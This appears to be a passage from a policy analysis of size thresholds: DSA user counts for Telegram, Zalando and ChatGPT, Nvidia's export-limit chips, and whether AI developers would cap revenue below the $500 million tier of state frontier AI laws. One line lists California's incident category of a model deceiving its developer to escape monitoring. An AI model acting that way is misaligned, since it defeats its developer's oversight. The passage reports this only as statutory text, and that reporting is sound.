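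When the next update was due, in August 2024, Telegram said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. A Commission spokesperson asked for a precise number, according to Gulf News' *Telegram could face greater EU scrutiny*, and the Commission admitted to doubts about Telegram's claims. Its Joint Research Centre began its own count, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*. The Belgian regulator that supervises Telegram told Kroet that different ways of counting active users could give different numbers, but that it had received no figure above 45 million.

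The question was still open two years later. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* uses the same phrase for February 2026, again without a number. Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026) reports that Austria asked the EU in August 2026 to designate Telegram and to take closed groups into account, and that the Commission was examining whether Telegram had passed the threshold. Telegram was not on the Commission's list in early November.

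The evidence that Telegram has more than 45 million EU users is circumstantial. In 2024 it claimed more than 900 million users worldwide, and it has since passed one billion. If its EU users had grown at the same rate from 41 million, it would now have about 45.6 million. But the growth may have been mostly outside Europe, and the 41 million apparently included people who only send private messages. On the other hand, anyone can read a public channel without subscribing, so Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón reasonably doubt that Telegram's figures include everyone its channels reach.

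Telegram's refusal to give a number is suspicious, but Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, does not give one either. It says only that it had "well below 45 million" EU users in the second half of 2025. A company may withhold the number because it does not want competitors and advertisers to know how few users it has.

If Telegram is undercounting its users, the public loses the protection that comes with designation. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found 19 Telegram channels, in 19 languages, that appeared to belong to one pro-Kremlin disinformation network. If designated, Telegram would have to assess and reduce the risk of such coordinated manipulation. Its current duties are largely limited to illegal content, and most of this manipulation is legal.

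### Zalando's day in court

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, openly disputed its user count. It sells its own stock alongside other companies' goods, and it argued that only people exposed to the other companies' offers should count. The Commission designated it in April 2023 on the basis of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, which it calculated from the value of its partners' sales, according to Euronews (2025).

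In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Zalando's appeal against its designation as a very large online platform, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando could not separate visitors who had seen information from outside sellers from those who had not, so the court allowed the Commission to assume that all of them had. Sales are a poor measure of exposure because many people view outside sellers' products without buying anything. Zalando intended to keep contesting the designation, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. The Commission's list still shows Zalando with 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content.

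The ruling makes it harder to escape the duties through incomplete records, because a platform that can't tell which users saw its partners' goods may have to count them all. It also gives platforms a reason to keep records that show this. A shop that could show that only 26.8 million people had seen its partners' goods would have a much better case than Zalando had, even if it sold just as much.

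Designation is also reversible, so a platform that crosses the threshold by accident can get out again. The Commission designated Stripchat, an adult site, in December 2023, and ended the designation in May 2025 after the site's user numbers turned out to be below 45 million. The extra duties stopped four months later, about 21 months after the site was designated. Stripchat also challenged the original decision and lost, because the Commission had been entitled to rely on the information available at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*.

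### ChatGPT passes the threshold

A declared user count just under the 45 million threshold does not show manipulation, because a growing service passes through that range before crossing the threshold. OpenAI declared 41.3 million EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. It had declared 11.2 million only a few months earlier, and the number kept rising. Someone who looked only at that spring's figures might have suspected bunching by both OpenAI and Telegram, whose number was almost exactly the same.

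The declared figure was 159.1 million when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

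OpenAI counts only people who use the search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. Even so, the count at designation was three and a half times the threshold of 45 million, and no plausible change of method would have brought it below that.

This is the only case here of an AI developer reaching a legal size threshold, and it is weak evidence of how a developer would act if it expected to end up only slightly over one. To stay below 45 million users, OpenAI would have had to turn away more than 70 percent of the ChatGPT search users it had by August 2026.

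Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, declared 46.6 million users, and the Commission designated it on the same day as ChatGPT. With a count about 3.5 percent lower, it would have avoided designation. The result depends so much on the counting method that Roblox could probably have argued for a lower number. It may have thought the duties tolerable, or the argument too risky after Zalando's defeat.

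The cases of Roblox and Telegram don't show whether platforms bunch below 45 million users. Testing for bunching would require user counts for all services near the threshold, but the Commission's list covers only the services it has designated. Many services below the threshold describe their user numbers in words instead of giving a figure. The polynomial methods used to study French firms and American banks cannot be applied here because data are missing for the part of the distribution where bunching would appear.

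### Chips built to fit an export limit

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) defined the restricted chips by their technical specifications, including how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips working together. An exporter could avoid the restriction by keeping the speed below 600 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

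Nvidia's A100 chip ran at exactly 600. The company made a version for Chinese customers, the A800, which ran at 400. A spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that buyers could not program it to exceed the limit, The Express Tribune reported. Nvidia later added the H800, which also stayed below 600, according to Fortune (2023).

The slower connection made the A800 less useful in a large cluster, but Nvidia left the chip's peak processing performance unchanged, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted. The change let Nvidia keep selling in a market where it had expected $400 million of sales in a single quarter. Nvidia did this publicly, and the product complied with the rule.

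The A800 differs from bunching by firms because the limit applied to the product, regardless of Nvidia's size. Nvidia also had a much stronger incentive than firms in most of the cases above. A chip over the limit needed an export licence, which the government could refuse, so Nvidia risked losing the sale altogether. A firm that crosses a size threshold keeps its customers but has to pay for compliance. Nvidia's quick response therefore doesn't show that technology companies would do the same to avoid a modest compliance bill.

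Nvidia's case shows how quickly a company can adapt when a rule measures something only loosely connected to the government's concern. US officials were worried about Chinese supercomputers, and they used the speed of the links between chips as a proxy for a chip's usefulness in one. Nvidia could cut that speed by a third and still sell a powerful chip.

A year later the government changed the measure, and slowing the links no longer kept a chip outside the rules. The 2023 rules cover a chip if its total processing performance is high enough, or if it reaches set levels of both total performance and performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The density test was meant to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by assembling many weaker chips, which is somewhat like splitting a firm into companies that are each below a threshold. Simpson Thacher expected the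 new rules to cover the A800 and H800, along with Nvidia's L40S and Intel's Gaudi2.

### When giving up revenue would pay

The cost of staying under a limit depends on whether the company has to lose customers to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform earns €10 a year from each EU user, saves almost nothing by serving fewer users, and that designation would cost it €20 million a year. With 50 million users, it would have to turn away at least 5 million people to get below a limit of 45 million and would lose €50 million a year, so it would accept the duties of designation. With 46 million, it would lose only about €10 million, so turning people away would be cheaper. The two costs are equal at 47 million users.

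A real response is therefore plausible only in a narrow range. At 10 percent growth a year, the platform in this example would go from 45 to 47 million users in less than six months.

A reporting response remains worthwhile over a much wider range of user counts. If leaving out logged-out visitors brought a count of 60 million down to 44 million, the platform would save the same €20 million and lose no revenue. It would pay its lawyers and risk a fine or a ruling like the one against Zalando. French employers near 50 staff seem to have made a similar calculation when they understated their headcounts.

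The disputes over Telegram and Zalando were about how to count users, and Nvidia changed a product to keep its sales. None of the three is known to have given up substantial revenue to stay below a limit. These cases are limited evidence that companies don't hold back, because a company can do so without anyone noticing. For example, if a messaging service never offered public channels in Europe because it feared designation, there would be no user count to dispute.

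Companies have less room for this kind of argument when the threshold is based on revenue, such as the $500 million in the state AI laws, than when it is based on users. They already record their sales for investors and tax authorities, but they count monthly users mainly because the Digital Services Act requires it.

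## Size tiers in AI safety law and the cost of crossing them

A frontier developer with $490 million in yearly revenue already has legal duties in California. If its revenue grows to $510 million, it keeps those duties and takes on several more. Only the additional duties give it a reason to stay below the threshold, so crossing it costs much less than obeying the whole law.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the heaviest Illinois duties don't begin until 2028. All three laws have two tiers. The lower tier covers every developer that passes the 10^26-operation test. A developer is in the upper tier if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

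A developer with $510 million in gross revenue in 2026 is therefore large for all of 2027, even if its revenue falls that year. If its 2027 revenue is $490 million, it is no longer large in 2028. Because the laws count gross revenue, a developer that loses money can still be large.

### What every frontier developer must do

California requires little of a developer in the lower tier, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When the developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer can include all this in a system card, the technical description that many developers already publish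 with their models.

The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this results in death or injury
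- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most developers will presumably have nothing to report in most years.

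Developers in both tiers are also forbidden to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or to punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

### What California adds above $500 million

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with its reasons
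- add to each transparency report a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- let safety staff report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and inform its directors every quarter.

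The framework may be the most expensive item. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it prevents theft of unreleased weights, and how it responds to incidents. But the law sets no standard for the developer's answers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

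The developer therefore partly chooses its own compliance cost. It might promise a short set of tests before each release, or months of work by outside specialists. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so one that mainly wants to avoid trouble has a reason to promise little.

### What New York and Illinois add

Legal summaries disagree about which models New York's act covers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that the original act generally covered a model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. A law-firm summary published by Mondaq (2026) in July still describes that test as part of the law, but the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits it and uses the same two tests as California. The summary also puts New York's threshold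 for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or injuries, while the amended text puts it at 50.

Dropping the cost test could bring more developers under New York's act over time. As computing gets cheaper, training a model with 10^26 operations may cost well under $100 million, and the act will still cover that model.

New York requires much the same framework as California, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The developer also needs the state's agreement to use any schedule for the internal-use summaries other than every three months. The amended act doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel.

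New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and to pay a share of the office's costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or has owned that much in the past five years. Some founders and investors may dislike this disclosure more than the fee.

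Illinois requires a similar filing and fee from 2027, renewed yearly. It is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor examines unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

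The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the statute, the 90 days are a grace period before the duty starts, although the National Law Review (2026) describes them as a deadline for hiring an auditor. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would become large on 1 January 2028, and its audit duty would begin at the end of March.

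The table compares the three laws for a large developer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework due from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
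| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Complying with all three laws should cost much less than three times what it costs to comply with one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definitions and requirements closely follow those of the other two states. A developer can probably write one framework that satisfies all three, then deal separately with the filings, the fees and the Illinois audit.

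### Fines also begin at $500 million

In all three laws, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with $490 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so. At $510 million, the same failure could cost it $1 million in each state. Crossing the threshold therefore also makes it riskier to breach duties the developer already had.

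Smaller developers still face some legal risk. In California, for example, a safety employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover legal fees.

The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of $500 million. If a developer published no framework, and each state treated this as a single first violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a developer's disclosure statement is missing, or $365,000 over a year. Repeated violations would cost more, and a developer might lose customers if a state attorney general publicly sued it.

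Since New York amended the RAISE Act, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller fines weaken the incentive to comply, but they also weaken the incentive to stay below the threshold, because a developer has little reason to turn away customers to avoid duties it could ignore for a small fine.

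### How California arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered all developers that passed the computing threshold, whatever their revenue. That month, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

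By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature had also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other business groups opposed it unless it was amended further. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it.

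The September version also created the lower tier. Under the July proposal, all of a large developer's duties would have begun at $100 million in revenue. The final law gives every frontier developer a few duties and adds the rest at $500 million. These changes made the notch smaller and moved it to a higher revenue.

The threshold may change again. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The last is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance which tier it will be in, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check its tier.

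The department can't change the definitions itself, because its report goes to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change them by regulation. Even so, a developer planning to hold its revenue at $490 million for several years could give up sales and then see the legislature lower the threshold. Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make in implementing it.

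The duties could grow as well. New York's office can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York will publish yearly reports with recommended changes starting in 2028, and Illinois will do the same starting in 2029. A developer deciding whether to cross the threshold in 2027 can't be sure what its duties will be in 2030.

### Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its upper tier, for models presumed to pose "systemic risk", if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Smaller firms get simpler ways to comply, but no general exemption from these duties. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million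 in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A developer could therefore have far less than $500 million in revenue and still be too big for the simpler rules.

A developer that sells such a model in Europe therefore can't escape the EU duties by holding down its revenue. It also has less to gain in the United States from staying below $500 million, because it already has to do much of the risk assessment that the states require of large developers.

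Congress could still replace the state tiers. The federal proposals of 2026 included a House bill, H.R. 9925, and a draft that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, criticised in October. In November, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate advanced AI. The Trump administration had strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Mondaq, but Illinois passed its bill by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

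California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law could also make the state duties cheaper to meet without abolishing them. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. Illinois allows a developer to meet its whole act by following a suitable federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A developer that expects either kind of federal law soon may see less reason to restrict its growth now.

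### What the added duties might cost

The statutes set out duties but don't state what compliance would cost, so the figures below are illustrative and not drawn from any developer's accounts. The low case assumes a developer that already publishes a framework, tests its models for catastrophic risks and has an anonymous reporting channel. The high case assumes a developer that has none of these and adopts an ambitious framework.

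| Added yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to maintain the framework and write summaries | $0.6 million | $4 million |
| Risk testing and outside evaluators | None | $10 million |
| Illinois audit | $0.25 million | $3 million |
| Legal advice and anonymous reporting channel | $0.05 million | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois fees | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Total | $1 million | $20 million |

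The low case assumes two extra employees at $300,000 each, and the high case assumes ten at $400,000 each. The total cost is 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue in the low case and 4 percent in the high case. Before 2028, when there is no Illinois audit, the totals would be $0.75 million and $17 million.

Alvero and colleagues estimated that the extra duties on a US bank with just over $50 billion in assets cost it about $4 million a year, which is within the range in the table. A bank's duties are quite different, so this doesn't confirm the range, but it suggests that a few million dollars a year is a plausible cost for this sort of regulation.

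Risk testing makes up half of the high total and is the item most open to dispute. California's law requires a developer to describe its approach to testing and then follow it, so a developer that wanted to minimize spending could promise much less than $10 million of testing. The total might then be closer to $10 million than $20 million, though the developer would have to explain a thin framework to its customers, and in Illinois an auditor would examine its internal controls.

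The state fees depend partly on how many other developers are large. Both states divide their administrative costs among large developers "pro rata", but neither statute specifies whether this means equally or in proportion to something such as revenue. If the two offices together cost $10 million a year and five developers split this equally, each would pay $2 million. If one dropped below the threshold, the other four would each pay $2.5 million. If they split the costs by revenue instead, a developer just above the threshold would pay much less than the largest ones.

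Some costs are one-time. A developer has to write its first framework, hire people to run it and perhaps improve the security of its weights. California's law has no grace period for the framework, so a developer that expects to end the year above $500 million should have one ready by 1 January, and will spend some of the money while still below the threshold. As with the French works council, a one-time cost can lead a firm to delay crossing the threshold but gives it no reason to shrink afterwards.

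The table leaves out effects that are hard to express in dollars. A developer may worry that its published risk assessments will help competitors or alarm customers. The laws limit this problem by letting developers remove trade secrets and security details if they explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The duties may also bring in business, since a bank or hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might prefer the one with an independent audit. That would offset part of the cost of complying.

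### Developers that already have a framework

The cost of crossing a size threshold includes only what a developer would not have done anyway. If a developer already spends $15 million a year on safety testing and reports, and would need to spend $16 million to comply as a large developer, crossing costs it $1 million a year, although its accounts might list all $16 million as compliance spending. Companies that publish what these laws cost them will have a reason to quote the larger number, much as banks seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act.

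The California legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all developers reported enough. Under the law, a developer can put the required risk summaries in the system card it would publish anyway, and can adapt its existing framework if that doesn't yet cover all ten subjects.

The main change for such a developer is that its promises become enforceable. Before, it could quietly drop a test that was delaying a release. As a large developer, it must publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, and it risks a fine if it skips the test without changing the framework. Lawyers will probably want to review every sentence of the framework. They may also remove some commitments that the company was willing to make when nobody could enforce them, which would reduce both the cost of compliance and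 the public's protection.

The legislature's finding was about major developers, and the low figure fits them best. A younger company approaching $500 million may have published much less, which would put its cost closer to the high figure. But if it sells its frontier model in Europe, it should already be doing much of the testing, so its cost is more likely to be several million dollars a year than $20 million.

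## Whether an AI developer would cap revenue or delay growth

The prediction that AI developers will limit their growth to stay below $500 million in revenue comes largely from critics of the threshold. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US policy group, made it in *More on SB 53*, a post in his newsletter *Getting Out of Control*, shortly before California's bill passed. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned of "cliff effects that distort firm growth" and cited France's 50-employee threshold. He added that thresholds can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with the leading companies.

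Chilson thinks the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, but he also gives practical reasons for exempting smaller developers. Compliance programmes are expensive, and the exemption may stop the law from protecting incumbents. He objects, however, that revenue has nothing to do with risk, since a powerful model is no safer when a small company trains it.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a similar worry among unnamed observers, who fear that a "regulatory cliff" might lead companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid $500 million in revenue. Neither Chilson nor Brookings estimates what a developer would gain by doing so.

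### The sizes at which stopping would pay

The calculations here are illustrative. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer $10 million a year, about the middle of the range from $1 million to $20 million worked out above. Suppose also that half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit. A developer that would otherwise have revenue of R million dollars gives up 0.5 × (R − 500) million in profit by stopping at $500 million. That equals the $10 million it saves when

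R = 500 + 10/0.5 = 520

The dominated range therefore runs from $500 million to $520 million. A developer heading for $510 million would give up $5 million in profit to save $10 million, so it gains by stopping at $500 million. A developer heading for $600 million would give up $50 million in profit to save the same $10 million.

Whether a developer ever faces this choice depends on how fast it grows. If revenue triples every year, the first yearly total above $500 million must lie somewhere between $500 million and $1.5 billion. Assume that the total is equally likely to fall in any equal percentage step of that interval. The chance that it falls in the dominated range is then

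ln(1.04) / ln(3) = 3.6 percent

because $520 million is 4 percent above the threshold. (If every dollar amount in the interval were equally likely instead, the chance would be 2 percent.) For a firm growing 5 percent a year, the first total above the threshold lies between $500 million and $525 million, and the chance is about 80 percent. At 20 percent growth it is 22 percent, and at 50 percent growth it is 10 percent.

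Even a firm that holds its revenue at $500 million to stay below the threshold usually delays crossing it by only a year. If the firm could have had $510 million in revenue this year and is growing at 5 percent, it could have about $535 million next year, and staying at $500 million would then cost it almost $18 million in profit. An AI developer whose potential revenue triples from $510 million would have to turn away more than $1 billion in sales the following year to stay at $500 million.

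The table shows the results as both assumptions vary. Each cell gives the top of the dominated range and, in brackets, the chance that a developer tripling its revenue every year would land in that range.

| Yearly cost of crossing | 20% of extra revenue is profit | 50% is profit | 70% is profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $505 million (0.9%) | $502 million (0.4%) | $501 million (0.3%) |
| $10 million | $550 million (8.7%) | $520 million (3.6%) | $514 million (2.6%) |
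| $20 million | $600 million (16.6%) | $540 million (7.0%) | $529 million (5.1%) |
| $50 million | $750 million (36.9%) | $600 million (16.6%) | $571 million (12.2%) |

A developer that earns little on each sale has the least to lose by refusing one. If competition pushed margins down to 20 percent, the dominated range would be two and a half times as wide as it is at 50 percent. The 70 percent column is realistic for at least one company. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, averaged gross margins of 70 percent in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.)

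Crossing the threshold would have to cost much more to reverse the result for fast-growing developers. If half of extra revenue is profit, a developer heading for $600 million would stay below the threshold only if crossing cost it more than $50 million a year. A developer whose revenue triples every year would have an even chance of landing in the dominated range if crossing cost about $183 million a year, or 37 percent of revenue at the threshold.

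### Raising prices instead of refusing customers

This arithmetic may overstate what a developer loses by staying small, because it assumes that the developer turns away typical customers. The developer could raise its prices instead. A company that already charges the most profitable price loses little profit by charging somewhat more, since it sells less but earns more on each sale.

The developer heading for $600 million in revenue spends $300 million serving its customers. Suppose it has set its most profitable price, and each 1 percent rise in price reduces usage by about 2 percent. If it charged 20 percent more, usage would fall by 31 percent and revenue would fall to $500 million. The cost of serving customers would also fall, to $208 million, so profit would drop only from $300 million to $292 million. The developer would give up about $8 million in profit to avoid a cost of $10 million.

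On these assumptions, staying below the threshold would be worthwhile for a developer whose revenue would otherwise be no more than about $610 million. A developer whose revenue triples every year would have an 18 percent chance of landing between the threshold and that figure. A developer in that range would resemble the French firms, which lose little by forgoing their last few hires. A developer growing 5 percent a year might stay below the threshold for about four years.

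For a fast-growing developer, however, the lost customers matter more than this year's profit. If the same developer expected to triple its revenue to $1.8 billion next year and make $900 million on it, a lasting loss of 0.2 percent of that business would cancel the remaining saving. A price rise that drives away nearly a third of usage could easily cause a loss that large, because some customers would move their software to a competitor's model and stay there. Raising prices is therefore a plausible way to avoid the threshold only for a developer whose growth has already slowed.

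### Revenues of actual developers

Reported revenues usually can't be compared directly with the threshold, because AI companies tend to quote a run rate, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, while the state laws count gross revenue over a calendar year. A fast-growing company's December run rate is well above its revenue for the year.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $5 billion in July 2025, according to *Cohere at $150M ARR* by the investment-research firm Sacra. It was about $9 billion by the end of 2025. A company growing ninefold in a year would go from $500 million to $520 million in about a week. OpenAI grew more slowly, but its annualized revenue more than tripled, to $20 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*.

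The French developer Mistral is much closer to the threshold. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that its run rate was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. In September the company expected its annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, to pass $1 billion during 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

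If Mistral's monthly sales rise steadily between those two levels, its revenue for 2026 will be about $660 million. In January, Mensch forecast revenue of more than €1 billion ($1.2 billion) for the year, according to Telecomlive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue*. That is hard to reconcile with a run rate that passes $1 billion only late in the year, so he may have meant the run rate.

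On the lower estimate, Mistral would have to give up $160 million in sales to stay at $500 million in 2026. If half of that were profit, it would lose $80 million to avoid about $10 million in costs. Raising prices would be cheaper but would still cost it about $19 million.

Cohere is still below the threshold. Its annualized revenue was $70 million at the start of 2025, as Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi reported in *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*. It reached $150 million by October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025), and BetaKit reported $240 million for the year. In a press release, Cohere (2026) said its recurring revenue had grown 165 percent in the year to the third quarter, which suggests about $400 million.

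If Cohere kept growing at the pace of those nine months, its revenue would be about $340 million in 2026 and $670 million in 2027. It would pass the $500 million threshold without reporting a yearly total near it. To stay at the threshold in 2027, it would have to refuse about $170 million in sales, giving up nearly $120 million in profit at a 70 percent margin. Its planned merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, would raise its revenue further.

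The table compares the four companies by estimated calendar-year revenue, assuming steady growth within each year.

| Developer | Reported or implied annualized revenue | Estimated calendar-year revenue | Multiple of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 billion, 2025 | $12 billion in 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | $9 billion, end of 2025 | $3.6 billion in 2025 | 7 |
| Mistral | $1 billion, expected by end of 2026 | $660 million in 2026 | 1.3 |
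| Cohere | $400 million, September 2026 | $340 million in 2026 | 0.7 |

Both smaller companies also have investors who are paying for growth. Sacra calculated that investors valued Mistral at about 34 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. If investors mistook a deliberate cap for weak demand, a company's valuation could fall by many times what it saved on compliance. The company could explain its reasons privately, but it would then have to persuade investors that the saving was worth the lost sales.

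Cohere has a more specific reason to keep growing. Canada's government has agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) in the company (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). The government will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones, and the minister responsible said that "jobs and revenue targets are key", according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. The detailed terms are not public, but if missing a revenue target delayed even a tenth of the money, Cohere would be waiting for $114 million to save perhaps $10 million.

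### Reaching the computing threshold

Revenue matters under these laws only if a company is a frontier developer, and it isn't clear that Mistral or Cohere is one. Reports of their latest funding describe plans for larger models but don't give the amount of computing either company has used to train a model. Cohere plans to spend part of its new money on computing for "frontier-level enterprise models", but that description doesn't establish whether training will exceed 10^26 operations.

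There is slightly more evidence about Mistral. Mensch said that its new funding would give it an "amount of compute that is very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that the latest models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were below the computing threshold in October 2025. But the DeepSeek comparison is a year old, and the computing a company owns differs from the amount it uses to train one model.

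The order in which a company crosses the two thresholds affects what it can avoid. If Mistral has $660 million in revenue when it first starts a training run above 10^26 operations, it will take on the duties of both tiers. If 2026 is the first year its revenue passes $500 million, the heavier duties will apply from January 2027. Mistral would have had no reason to limit its revenue before becoming a frontier developer, but it might have a reason to keep the training run at or below 10^26 operations.

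Many companies outside AI are in the same position. Chilson cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The laws may discourage such companies from training their own frontier models, though he expects most of them to license one anyway because training is expensive. The revenue threshold gives them no reason to shrink, since a large retailer would not give up most of its sales to avoid a few million dollars in compliance costs.

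Limiting computing may also become easier over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives 16 months as a typical time for algorithmic efficiency to double, which would halve the computing needed for the same result. At that rate, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could wait about nine months and train an equally capable model with 10^26. Competitors would have improved their models by then, so waiting would suit a company that sells reliable business software better than one trying to offer the best model.

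More companies will probably have to make choices like these. According to Mondaq, a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, and analysts projected that about 30 would by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may develop several of these models, so the number of developers will be smaller. Some developers may have large training runs but little revenue, which leaves them in the lower tier without trying to stay there.

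### When waiting is more plausible

Frontier developers are most likely to bunch if their revenue is close to $500 million and their growth has slowed to 5 or 10 percent. None of the four companies in the table currently fits that description. Such a developer could emerge if the market for AI models matured, or if a company settled into a niche such as models for one language or industry. A lost contract could also slow growth for a single year, leaving a developer that had planned for $600 million in revenue with $505 million.

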